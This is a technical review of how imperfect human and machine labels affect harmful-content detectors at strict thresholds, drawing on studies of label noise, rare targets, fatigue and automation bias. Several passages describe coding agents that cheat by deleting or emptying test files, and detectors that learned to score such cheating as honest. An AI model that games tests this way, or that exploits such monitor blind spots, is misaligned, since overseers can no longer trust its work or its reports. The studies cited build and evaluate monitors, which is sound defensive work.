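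A detector that operates at F = 0.1% uses only the top of its ranking, and it learns what belongs there from a few positive examples. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) proves that when positives are rare, the error in a logistic regression's coefficients shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of positives, not the total number of examples. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) extends the result to non-linear models. A million labels with 100 positives therefore carry information on the scale of 100 cases.

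When there are so few true positives, a handful of false ones can fill the top of the ranking. Suppose harmless traffic consists of 500 equally common kinds of conversation, and a reviewer with f = 0.05 has labelled two of each. The reviewer has a 1 in 400 chance of wrongly flagging both conversations of a given kind, which would leave the detector with only positive labels for that kind. The chance of this happening to at least one of the 500 kinds is 71%. If f were 0.01, it would be 5%.

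Suppose the unlucky kind is crime fiction, and the detector learns to rank all of it above every harmful conversation. Crime fiction makes up 0.2% of harmless traffic, or 2,000 in every million harmless conversations. At F = 0.1%, the detector can flag only 1,000 of that million, and all of them will be crime fiction, so T falls to zero, even if it was 40% before. But the AUC falls by at most 0.002, because each harmful conversation drops below at most another 0.2% of the harmless ones. A real detector would share information between similar kinds of conversation, which would soften the effect, but the AUC would still be a poor indicator of the damage.

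Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, measured how much the top of a ranking depends on a few positives. They trained activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect spam emails and dishonest answers. Each probe was trained with 1 to 10 positive examples and measured on both AUC and T at F = 1%.

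Doubling the number of spam examples with a language model improved the best five probes about as much as doubling the number of real examples would have. It raised their AUC by 0.026 on average, but T at F = 1% by 10.4 percentage points. Performance fell when the language model made ten or twenty times as many examples. The researchers suspected that the probes were learning the style of the generated emails.

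Adding harmless examples helped too. With 1 to 10 positives, training on 1,750 legitimate emails, rather than only as many as there were spam emails, raised T on the spam task by 9.3 points and AUC by 0.045. On the dishonesty task, using the 340 available honest answers raised T by 3.4 points and AUC by 0.055. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUC almost disappeared on both tasks. When the spam probes were tested on text messages instead of emails, the extra harmless examples raised AUC by 0.012 but lowered T by 3.1 points, so a team that compared detectors only by AUC would have chosen the worse one for a strict threshold.

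Tyagi and Heimersheim found that the top of the ranking is sensitive to the number of positives. They did not test wrong labels, so their results don't show how much damage false positive labels do. That damage could be serious, because a reviewer with f = 0.05 who labelled the 1,750 legitimate emails would have added about 88 of them to the ten real examples of spam.

The top of the ranking can also get worse while overall performance improves, even with perfect labels. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, compared uncertainty sampling with random sampling on a data set of telescope signals, using 120 correct labels. Uncertainty sampling raised balanced accuracy (the average of T and 1 − F) by 1.1 points, but lowered T by 3.2 points at F = 1% and by 9.2 points at F = 10%. Positives made up 65% of this data set, so rarity can't explain the result. This may be because uncertainty sampling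 selects examples near the middle of the ranking, where labels help place the boundary between the classes but do little to sort the highest scores.

### Experiments that combine rare targets with wrong labels

Researchers have often studied rarity and label noise separately. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 data sets. They varied the share of positives from 5% to 95% in one experiment and flipped up to half the labels in another. They did not combine the two, and they measured only AUC.

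Nuggehalli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested label errors and rare positives together in *Improved Algorithm for Deep Active Learning under Imbalance via Optimal Separation*. In one test, a neural network had to find one category of picture among 50,000 small photographs, about 1% of which belonged to that category. The researchers corrupted 10%, 15% or 20% of the labels at random. The 20% rate is equivalent to a reviewer with r = 0.8 and f = 0.2, who by the cost formula would need 46 times as many labels as a perfect one. In a random batch of 1,000 pictures, such a reviewer would label 8 correctly as positive and 198 wrongly as positive.

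At this level of noise, the existing active learning methods did worse than random sampling, including GALAXY, which had been the best without noise. GALAXY sorts the pictures by score, finds every place in the list where the label changes from one class to the other, and requests more labels there. Each wrong label creates a false boundary, and GALAXY uses part of its budget requesting labels around it. Nuggehalli and colleagues prove that with only 5% of labels wrong and 100 labels in a round, the chance of finding at least one false boundary is at least 92%.

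DIRECT looks for the single cut-off that leaves the fewest labelled pictures on the wrong side. It uses half of each round's labelling budget to find that cut-off and half to label the pictures closest to it. One wrong label changes the count of pictures on the wrong side by only one, so it rarely moves the cut-off far. In the paper that introduced it, DIRECT matched the balanced accuracy of random sampling with less than 40% of the labels under 20% label noise. With clean labels, it did slightly worse than GALAXY.

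These results support the claim that noise and rarity together can badly harm active learning, but they also show that a better selection rule can avoid much of the damage. They are less informative about strict thresholds, because balanced accuracy weights T and F equally. A detector with T = 90% and F = 5% has a balanced accuracy of 92.5%, yet it would raise 50,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations.

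In Uy's experiments, by contrast, 37% to 65% of the cases were positive, and uncertainty sampling had higher average balanced accuracy than random sampling even when 30% of the labels were wrong. The formula for how many more labels are needed to offset errors would predict a difference in this direction. With evenly balanced classes, flipping 30% of the labels means 6.3 times as many are needed, compared with 46 times for 20% noise at a prevalence of 1%. But Uy used simpler data and a simpler model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

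Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, trained a pool of imperfect models to simulate human raters, so that harder images got more wrong labels. They then built data sets of equal size but different class balance from medical images and from photographs of cats and dogs. Wrong labels reduced average precision, a summary of precision across the ranking, more as the classes became more unequal. However, the researchers changed the class balance of the test set as well as the training set. Average precision depends on prevalence even when the ROC curve stays the same, so some of the extra loss may have come from the measure.

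Labels from machines show a similar pattern. *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied how to sort malicious Android apps into families. The labels come from antivirus programs, which often assign the wrong family when an app's code has been disguised. In one data set, the largest family has 1,530 apps while another has only 14. With 30% of the apps disguised, the paper's system had an accuracy of 0.871. Its macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all families and so counts small families as much as large ones, was 0.803 overall and 0.672 on the rare families alone. With 70% disguised, accuracy fell to 0.721, but macro-F1 fell much further, to 0.528. This suggests that the label errors did more harm to the smaller families, although some of those families may have been harder to recognise even with correct labels.

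None of these experiments measured how wrong labels affect T at a very low F when the target is rare. The case that the top of the ranking is fragile therefore rests on the mathematics and on what happens when clean positives are scarce.

### Richer queues and confirmed positives

But developers don't have to train a detector on a random sample. In a queue where 30% of the conversations are harmful, 89% of the careful reviewer's positive labels are correct, compared with 15% in a random sample. Active learning can produce batches with this high a share of positives, as it did in OpenAI's 2023 moderation pipeline.

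A second reader can also confirm the positive labels, which takes little work because there are few of them. In a random sample of 10,000 conversations, the second reader would check only the 585 that the first reader flagged. If the two readers make independent mistakes, this cuts the cost at η = 1% from 7.7 to 1.6.

These remedies make the argument against feedback much weaker, at least for kinds of harm that the detector already recognises. But filling the queue with likely positives is not the best policy. Nuggehalli and colleagues tested two methods that look for cases resembling known positives. Both collected more examples of the rare class than DIRECT did, but trained worse classifiers, because many of those examples added little new information. A queue of likely positives also misses harmful conversations that get low scores. To find new kinds of harm, reviewers have to read parts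 of the stream where positives are still rare, and where their false alarms again do full damage.

Software could try to clean the labels instead. Cormack and Grossman found that a system trained on a reviewer's judgments could help correct them, but it had thousands to learn from. In *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025) worked with only a few labels per class and found that leading methods for learning from noisy labels performed poorly. Some active learning methods designed for so few labels pick one case to represent a group of similar ones, so a single wrong label can misrepresent the whole group.

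Their solution trains several simple classifiers on different parts of the labelled data and treats a label as suspect if fewer than half of them agree with it. The system then picks another case from the same neighbourhood. This improved results on several image collections. When the target is rare, though, such a filter can flag the first correct example of a new kind of harm as a mistake. Zhang and colleagues ran into a related problem when their system replaced suspect labels with its own predictions. It mislabelled apps from rare families more often as the families became more unequal in size. They therefore gave those predictions very little weight in training, which limits the damage but leaves the detector dependent on the few rare examples whose original labels were not treated as suspect.

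## The case that fixed error rates misdescribe reviewers

The proof that random errors leave the ranking intact and the formula for extra labels both treat r and f as fixed properties of a reviewer. The third view is that they depend on the case and the conditions of review. A reviewer might catch 95% of open threats but 40% of veiled ones, do worse at the end of a shift, and perform differently again when the screen shows the detector's score. An engineer who simulates reviewers with r = 0.9, then 0.8, then 0.7 could therefore get reassuring results at every setting and still be wrong about real reviewers, because none of the simulations includes errors that vary with the case or the conditions.

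Even the wording of the question changes the error rates. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-5.2 to label 25,974 German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. The model flagged 7,847 comments when given a single overall question, but 5,651 when asked separately whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays them negatively. Human annotators were sensitive to the wording too. Their agreement was 0.175 in a pilot with one overall question, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar scale after the switch to two questions.

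### Hard cases and private definitions

Most obviously, error rates can vary with difficulty. Pairs of Hakimi and colleagues' annotators agreed on 56% to 69% of comments about contested topics and on more than 90% of comments about clear-cut ones. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues found a similar spread among barristers reviewing documents for a billion-dollar Irish lawsuit. The barristers worked in pairs and shared 10% of their documents so that the organisers could compare them. Agreement ranged from 97% on one category of document to 56% on another. But a different pair had earlier agreed on 89% of documents in that second category, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

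There is good evidence that many errors fall on easy cases. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, studied 49,285 judgments that law students and contract lawyers made for TREC, the retrieval conference. Participating teams appealed 2,976 of them, and a senior lawyer reversed 89% of those. When Grossman and Cormack reread a sample of the reversed documents, they found that nearly 90% were clear-cut and rightly reversed and only about 5% were arguable, though they had expected borderline cases. One assessor, asked for anything about destroying documents, had rejected an email whose sender planned to be "shredding 'till 11am". Such slips could happen on almost any document, so they roughly fit a reviewer with a fixed error rate.

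I think the share of careless errors is below 90%, though, because teams had every reason to appeal the mistakes they were sure they could get overturned.

Decisions were not very stable on blind rereading either. Grossman, who had been the senior lawyer on one topic, reconsidered ten disputed documents without seeing her earlier decisions and clearly reached the same decision on only five.

The barristers often disagreed substantially, and their disagreements don't look like random slips. Harbison and colleagues had pairs grade documents on a four-step scale, and in one category the two readers were at least two steps apart on 20% of the documents. Some reviewers had drifted into their own definition of relevance. In one four-person review, a barrister was still marking 97% of the 39th batch relevant when two colleagues had fallen to 15% and 3% and the fourth had run out of relevant documents.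 According to Harbison and colleagues, drifting reviewers had often come to associate certain words with relevance, usually wrongly. This is worse for a detector than carelessness, because the detector can learn the same associations. These observations come from a real lawsuit with no agreed right answers, and Harbison and colleagues accept that many of the outlying reviewers were not strictly wrong.

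### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Experts at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

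In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers take back a hasty answer, and most of the extra misses on rare targets disappeared. This suggests that people had fallen into a rhythm of pressing "no". Wolfe and colleagues replied the same year with harder images, where the extra misses persisted. They traced these misses to a change in how much evidence people demand before saying "yes", while the ability to tell targets from other objects stayed the same.

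That distinction matters for training because a reviewer who demands more evidence also raises fewer false alarms. Suppose r is 0.88 in a rich queue and 0.70 in a sparse one, as in the mammography study, and f falls from 0.05 to 0.01. At η = 1%, the cost formula implies that matching one clean label takes 8.1 labels from a lenient reviewer (at the rich-queue rates) and 3.5 from a strict one (at the sparse-queue rates). The strict reviewer's labels are more useful for training, even though that reviewer misses more than twice as much harm when making final decisions.

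Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people a series of dots and asked which were blue. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purple ones blue. Document assessors have behaved similarly. In an experiment by Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013), assessors who started with only irrelevant documents gave later documents higher relevance scores than those who started with relevant ones.

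The barristers seemed to do the opposite. Harbison and colleagues thought that the barristers were more willing to accept doubtful documents when a batch contained many relevant ones. They also thought reviewers became stricter when checking a sample of discarded documents, where finding little makes the review look complete. Such samples contain few relevant documents anyway, so it is hard to tell whether reviewers were responding to that rarity or to the incentive to find little.

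Feedback may explain some of the conflict. In *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that people who learned after each answer whether they were right became stricter as targets grew rare, while people who got no feedback became more lenient. Content moderators seldom find out whether a label was right, and reading a conversation is a different task from searching an image, so it is risky to assume that they behave like Wolfe's volunteers.

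### Workload and fatigue

Krupinski and colleagues (2010), in *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy*, tested 40 radiologists on finding fractures before and after a day's work. Their average AUC fell from 0.885 to 0.852. This drop is a small loss of ability to tell cases with fractures from those without, rather than a change in strictness.

A much larger trial found no benefit from managing fatigue. In English breast screening, two people read each batch of mammograms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had the second reader read some batches in a different order from the first, so that the two would not be tired when they reached the same women's mammograms. Among almost 1.2 million women, the readers detected cancer in 0.88% with the changed order and 0.87% with the usual one. Fatigue within a batch may matter little when professionals control their own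 pace.

Severe fatigue can reverse the advice that a fixed-rate model gives. With a constant r, sending one more dangerous case to a reviewer can only help, because an unreviewed one always gets through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who checks the actions of an AI coding agent and catches every dangerous one up to a certain number of reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. The guard could send any share of the 125 actions to the reviewer, starting with those it scored as riskiest.

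| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action for review is worse in each row, because reviewing harmless actions leaves less attention for dangerous ones. This result follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed and did not fit to human data. If the curve were as gentle as the one in Krupinski and colleagues' data, reviewing everything would probably be the best policy.

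Fatigue harms a detector's ranking less than it harms final decisions. If reviewers' fatigue is unrelated to which conversation they see next, every kind of conversation gets the same mix of fresh and tired readings. The chance of a positive label then follows the same straight line as before, with the average r and average f replacing the constants, so the ranking doesn't change. Sorting the queue by score breaks this condition because reviewers are then always tired when they reach the low-scoring conversations, including any new kinds of harm among them. Shuffling the queue prevents this by making fatigue unrelated to score again.

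### Seeing the machine's verdict

Most reviewers of flagged cases know that a machine flagged them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how much such knowledge can affect accuracy. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, and showed them a suggested grade for each, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right grade 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

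A detector's designer can use these figures to estimate how often reviewers copy the machine. Suppose a reviewer copies its verdict in a share c of cases and judges the rest independently. If the mammograms with right and wrong suggestions were equally hard to judge, c is the reviewer's accuracy when the suggestion is right minus their accuracy when it is wrong. That difference is about 60% for the least experienced radiologists and 37% for the most experienced.

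Suppose the careful reviewer from the running example copies the detector's verdict in 30% of cases. On flagged conversations, r rises from 0.9 to 0.93, but f rises from 0.05 to 0.335 because the reviewer now accepts many of the detector's false alarms. In a queue where 30% of conversations are harmful, label purity falls from 89% to 54%. On conversations the detector did not flag, r falls to 0.63. Testing this reviewer without showing the detector's verdict would still give r = 0.9 and f = 0.05.

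The lower r on unflagged cases resembles an effect seen in practice. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) compared readers of mammograms with and without prompts from detection software. When the software failed to mark a cancer, readers who used it were less likely to find the cancer than readers who did not.

There is less evidence about people who review AI agents. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) tested automatic labels on records of agents solving arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes gave wrong answers. The labels covered questions such as whether the agent had checked the calculator's result and whether its final answer was correct. One author reviewed 90 records with the automatic labels visible, and in 67 of them confirmed every label in one step instead of answering each question separately.

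This looks like automation bias, but the audit was not designed to test for it. The reviewer chose which records to read, and no one reviewed the same records under both conditions. Two other annotators labelled 40 randomly chosen records without seeing any labels, and they also agreed with the automatic label on every final answer. Agreement with the automatic label on whether the agent had checked a result was poor in both exercises. On a scale where 0 is chance, it was 0.29 for the author who saw the labels, and 0.28 and −0.18 for the two annotators who did not. The two annotators agreed with each other no better, at 0.29. The one-step confirmations may have been correct, but a reviewer who works this way gives little independent evidence that they are.

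### When varying errors keep the ranking

Errors that vary still leave the ranking intact if the chance of a positive label keeps rising with η. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, worked out the theory. Their starting point is the familiar formula, with r and f now free to differ for every conversation x:

P(positive label on x) = f(x) + (r(x) − f(x))η(x).

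When the rates are constant, r > f is enough to keep the order, but when they vary, the order can change even if r(x) > f(x) for every conversation. For example, the reviewer who copies 30% of verdicts gives positive labels to 33.5% of conversations of a flagged but entirely harmless kind, and to only 27.3% of an unflagged kind that is harmful 40% of the time. A detector trained on these labels ranks the harmless kind higher, as its predecessor did.

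Menon and colleagues proved that the order survives if three conditions hold together:

- The error rates depend only on a score that puts conversations in the same order as η, so two conversations with the same score get the same treatment.
- Both kinds of error are most common where η is near one half, and become rarer towards either end.
- The sum r + f never falls as η rises.

The third condition rules out a reviewer who becomes less ready to say "harmful", as measured by the sum r + f, when conversations are more likely to be harmful. Suppose f stays at 0.05, but r is 0.9 for conversations with η = 30% and only 0.4 for more ambiguous ones with η = 50%. The first kind gets positive labels 30.5% of the time and the second 22.5%, so the labels rank the two kinds in the wrong order. Hard cases are therefore a problem mainly when reviewers who are unsure call them harmless.

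When the conditions do hold, a detector can tolerate many errors. Menon and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten sixes from sevens after flipping labels, most often on digits that were easy to confuse. With 30% of the labels wrong, a standard linear method classified 94.5% of clean test digits correctly. The Isotron, an algorithm that also learns how the chance of a positive label rises with the score, classified 95.7% correctly. But the two digits were about equally common, and the researchers generated the errors to fit the theory.

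Accuracy is more robust than ranking when error rates vary between conversations. Suppose a reviewer is equally likely to err in either direction on a given conversation x, with probability e(x) below one half. A cut-off of 0.5 on the noisy scores then still separates the conversations that are more likely harmful than not, however e varies. Rare harms need much lower cut-offs, which do depend on the error rate. A cut-off of t on the true probability of harm, η, becomes t + e(x)(1 − 2t) on the noisy scores. If a company wants to review everything with at least a 5% chance of harm, the right cut-off is 5.9% where reviewers err 1% of the time and 23% where they err 20% of the time, so no single threshold is right for both.

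### Detectors that learned the flaws in their labels

The clearest recent example of a learned blind spot involves labels produced by a rule and a language model, without a human reviewer. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built detectors for coding agents that cheat, for instance by deleting a test instead of fixing the program. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems. A first screen sent an attempt to the judge, GPT-5.4, only if the solution was at least 20 characters long and the attempt had either passed the visible tests or changed the test file. Skipped attempts counted as honest. The researchers later checked these and found 8,413 more cases of cheating. In many of them, the agent had emptied the test file and written no solution.

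In the training data, the screen had caught 76% of the cheating, and the later corrections removed none of its positive labels. With a fixed-rate reviewer at r = 0.76 and f = 0, a detector would learn the same ranking as it would from perfect labels, but would need about a third more labels. But the screen's misses were all in a few kinds of cheating. Jiang and colleagues tested the resulting detectors on attempts with emptied test files, measuring how often each one scored a cheating attempt above an honest failure at the same problem. Guessing would give 0.5. Two detectors scored well below that because they had learned to treat emptied test files as a sign of honesty. The one that averages the agent's internal activations scored 0.16, and the one that reads them after asking the agent whether it answered truthfully scored 0.20.

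A third detector, which focuses on the few most suspicious moments in an attempt, scored 0.80 after training on the same flawed labels, so a blind spot in the labels doesn't always carry over in full to the detector. After the researchers corrected the labels and retrained the detectors, every one easily detected the previously missed cheating.

In a related experiment, Jiang and colleagues separated the effect of wrong labels from that of missing examples. They trained detectors to recognise only successful cheating, so that failed attempts to cheat counted as negatives. The detector based on a question about truthfulness then scored 0.16 at telling failed cheating from honest failure. It scored 0.64 when the researchers left the failed attempts out of training, so at least for this detector, mislabelling those cases did far more harm than omitting them. The detector that averages activations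 improved much less, from 0.47 to 0.55.

Hakimi and colleagues' TikTok study shows a milder kind of inheritance, in which classifiers picked up their labeler's readiness to flag comments. They trained the same four language models as classifiers on labels from people, from GPT-5.2 and from Qwen3.5, another language model, and tested all of them against the majority vote of human annotators. Qwen3.5 had flagged 31% of the comments and GPT-5.2 22%. Classifiers trained on Qwen3.5's labels made an average of 3.23 false alarms for each miss, compared with 2.15 for GPT-5.2's labels and 2.13 for people's.

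The labels also differed by topic. On comments about border control, GPT-5.2 flagged 49 percentage points more than people did, and Qwen3.5 flagged 55 points more. Hakimi and colleagues did not test whether the classifiers repeated this difference, and they found that the topic had a negligible effect on overall scores. In any case, an overall error rate would not show the difference between topics.

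Classifiers trained on the language models' labels were also more confident when wrong. They gave 11% to 39% of their errors a confidence above 0.9, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on people's labels. A system that sends reviewers only the cases the classifier is unsure about would therefore miss more of the first group's errors. But that group was also trained on over six times as many examples, which could itself have made it more confident.

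### Fixed rates as a worst case

People who use fixed-rate models can reply that they never meant the rates literally. If r is at least 0.7 and f at most 0.05 on every kind of conversation, engineers can use those worst values to get a safe estimate. This works for some quantities. Label purity depends only on the average r over harmful conversations and the average f over harmless ones, so the worst values give a true lower limit, which is 86% in a queue where 30% of conversations are harmful. Because r is at least 0.7, reviewers also miss at most 30% of harmful conversations.

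The reply fails for rankings, because the damage comes from error rates that differ between kinds of conversation. A simulation with r = 0.7 and f = 0.05 everywhere has no such differences, so it would leave the order intact. But if the rates can vary within those limits, reviewers might give positive labels to 5% of a harmless kind, while catching 70% of the harm in another kind and raising no false alarms there. The second kind is sure to rank higher only if more than 7.1% of it is harmful (0.05/0.7 = 0.071). If f is at most 0.005, the threshold drops to 0.7%. This guarantee is useful, and it again makes f the rate to control when harm is rare, but it is much weaker than the one the fixed-rate proof appears to give.

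The worst-case values must also hold for every kind of conversation, but testing reviewers on a mixed sample measures only their average. In HackTrace the average r was 0.76, but r was close to zero for attempts that emptied the test files and contained no solution, and the guarantee disappears when r is zero. Jiang and colleagues found this by judging a random sample of 1,000 attempts that the screen had skipped in the version where agents could edit the tests. Of these, 104 were cheating, and 99 of those used the same trick.

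## What simulations find when reviewer error rates are varied

Simulations can settle part of this dispute, because whoever runs them knows the truth about every case and sets the reviewer's error rates. According to the ranking proof, feedback keeps its value as long as r is above f. According to the cost formula, when the target is rare, much of this value disappears at error rates most people would call good. A company with a fixed number of readings to spend needs to know how inaccurate its reviewers can be before not updating the detector would be better, and whether active learning makes things worse by sending reviewers the cases they get wrong.

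### How to run the test

For the chat system in the running example, a sound sensitivity analysis would go like this:

1. Hold out a test set. Its labels must be correct, and the simulated errors must never touch it. It also has to be large, because at F = 0.1% even 100,000 harmless conversations yield only 100 false alarms.
2. Train a starting detector. Its T at F = 1% and at F = 0.1% is the result with no feedback.
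3. Lay out a grid of r and f. Even steps work for r, say from 1 down to 0.3. For f, the steps should be ratios, such as 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%, because the damage depends on how f compares with the prevalence.
4. Fix the budget in readings, for example ten rounds of 1,000. Every point on the grid gets the same number, however many of the labels turn out to be wrong.
5. Run the loop twice at each point, once with active learning choosing the cases and once with random selection. The simulated reviewer looks up the truth and answers "harmful" with probability r or f.
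6. Repeat with many random seeds, using the same seeds at every point. A few lucky positives can move T at F = 0.1% a long way.
7. Subtract the no-feedback result from each T. The points where the average gain is zero form the break-even line, beyond which feedback does harm. A second line marks where active learning and random selection tie.
8. Run the grid again with case-dependent errors that have the same average r and f. Any change in the two lines comes from the pattern of the errors, not their number.

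If the target changes over time, the simulation also has to use only the labels available at each point in time. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, first trained a malware detector with no human reviewer. At F = 0.5%, T was 72% when they used only the labels available at the time, and 91% when they used labels that antivirus companies had settled on months later. Their best simulated reviewers raised T from 72% to 89%. A simulation that used the later labels would have started at 91%, leaving feedback almost no room to improve the detector.

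### Where feedback starts to do harm

A small model shows roughly where the break-even line lies. In it, a detector has to learn which of two similar kinds of conversation is more often harmful, and it already has n clean labels for each kind. Reviewers add kn labels for each kind, and the engineers pool the old and new labels with equal weight.

Each new label widens the expected gap between the two counts of positives, but only by r − f times as much as a clean label would. It also adds chance variation of q(1 − q), where q = f + (r − f)η is the chance of a positive label. The detector becomes more likely to get the order right if the square of the gap grows faster than the variation, which works out as

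q(1 − q) / [η(1 − η)] < 2(r − f) + k(r − f)².

The table gives the highest f at which the new labels still help.

| Reviewer and share of harmful conversations | Very few new labels | As many new labels as old | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9, η = 1% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 8.2% |
| r = 0.5, η = 1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| r = 0.9, η = 30% | 31% | 43% | 68% |
| r = 0.5, η = 30% | 10% | 13% | 26% |

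At η = 1%, the careful reviewer (r = 0.9, f = 0.05) helps only once the new labels outnumber the old ones by more than five to one. At η = 30%, the same reviewer helps from the first label. As k grows, the line between reviewers who help and those who don't moves towards r = f, the boundary given by the ranking proof.

Noisy labels do harm in this model because they get as much weight as clean ones. Engineers who knew r and f could give each new label less weight, and extra labels would then never make the expected result worse. Real detectors share information between many kinds of conversation, so the table is a better guide to the shape of the line than to its exact position.

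### A malware detector at a strict threshold

Miller and colleagues set r and f separately and reported T at a low false positive rate, which few studies in this literature do. They used 1.1 million programs submitted over two and a half years to VirusTotal, a website that runs dozens of antivirus scanners on each file. Every week they retrained the detector and tested it on the following week's programs. They counted a program as malicious if at least four of 32 scanners flagged it, and they had doubtful programs rescanned at least eight months after the collection ended.

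The system labelled a program malicious without human help if the scanners agreed that it was, or if its own model gave it a very high score. It sent the highest-scoring of the remaining programs to a simulated reviewer and labelled everything else harmless.

| Reviews per day | Reviewer | T at F = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% |
| 10 | Perfect | 77% |
| 80 | Perfect | 89% |
| 80 | r = 0.9, f = 0.05 | 82% |

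Reviewer error removed 7 of the 17 points of feedback gain. The remaining 10 points were still twice the gain from ten perfect reviews a day. This result is the best evidence that feedback from ordinary reviewers can be worth having at a strict threshold, but it also shows that even a reviewer who makes few mistakes can cause a large loss.

Part of the loss may come from how Miller and colleagues weighted the labels. Reviewers read very few of the programs, so the researchers gave ten times the usual weight to any program that a reviewer called harmless. Missing a malicious program therefore does more damage than not reviewing it, because the program enters the training data as harmless with a weight of ten, while an unreviewed one enters as harmless with a weight of one.

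Sending reviewers the highest-scoring programs, rather than those the detector was least certain about (uncertainty sampling), improved detection by 17 percentage points. The system treated unreviewed programs as harmless, so a review changed the training labels mostly when the reviewer found a malicious program.

The simulated errors were random given a program's true label. Miller and colleagues left the comparison with real reviewers to future work.

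### Simulated network administrators

Dietz, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested a much wider range of simulated reviewers in *Certainly Uncertain*. These reviewers represent network administrators who identify what kind of traffic a record describes.

| Data set | Task | Records | Classes | Share of training data labelled at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tor | Identify the application | 3,360 | 8 | 10% |
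| VPN | Identify the application | 18,758 | 7 | 1% |
| Smart devices | Identify the type of device | 229,757 | 3 | 0.1% |
| Intrusions | Identify attacks | 692,703 | 6 | 0.01% |

The rest of the training data arrived in 25 batches. After each batch, the system sent the administrator the cases it was unsure about, added the answers to its training data and retrained a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. Seven administrators each knew the right answer with a fixed probability and otherwise guessed. The probabilities ran in equal steps from 1, for an expert, to 0, for one who always guessed. An eighth administrator was an adversary who swapped the labels according to a fixed pattern.

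The researchers ran the loop with and without self-training, in which the system also adds its own confident predictions to the training data as labels. They plotted the different administrators for the VPN data.

Without self-training, the more competent administrators steadily improved the classifier. The expert's classifier beat one trained on the correct labels for all the training data, probably because the expert had labelled only the informative cases. But the weakest administrators and the adversary made the classifier much worse. With self-training, the good administrators helped less because the system's own labels diluted theirs, and the weak ones did less harm. The administrator who knew a third of the answers first lowered the classifier's performance below its starting level and later raised it above that level.

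Dietz and colleagues also varied how confident the system had to be before it decided a case alone. Requiring more confidence sends more cases to the administrator. This helped when the administrator was an expert, helped less as the administrator got worse, and made the detector worse with the worst administrators, those past the break-even line.

These results are encouraging for imperfect reviewers, but random errors do less harm with seven classes than they would with two. With seven classes, an administrator who knows half the answers and guesses the rest is right about 57% of the time and gives any particular wrong answer only about 7% of the time, so the right label is easily the most common. If the same person had to say only whether a conversation was harmful, r would be 0.75 and f would be 0.25. At 1% prevalence, the cost formula implies that it would take 77 of these labels to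 match one clean label.

Varying a single competence level also covers only part of the grid. In a two-class task, every such administrator has r + f = 1, so even the second-best of the seven has an f of 8%. The sweep leaves out reviewers who miss a lot but rarely raise false alarms, who are the most useful kind when harm is rare.

Few other studies in the field have varied reviewer error. Dietz and colleagues list twelve earlier studies of active learning on network traffic, and only two of them varied the level of noise. One was about botnets of smart devices and the other about labelling network traffic for intrusion detection. Most of the twelve assumed that the administrator is always right.

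### Why errors near the boundary are worse

Dietz and colleagues compared active learning with random selection only for the expert, so their results don't show whether errors harm active learning more than they harm random selection. In theory, the answer depends on where the errors fall.

If conversations are arranged along a line from harmless to harmful, a detector has to find the point where they become harmful. Locating that point to within 0.1% of the line's length takes about 1,000 perfect labels if the conversations are chosen at random. An active learner can instead request a label at the middle of the line, discard the half that the label rules out, and repeat. Ten labels are enough, because halving the line ten times leaves about a thousandth of it.

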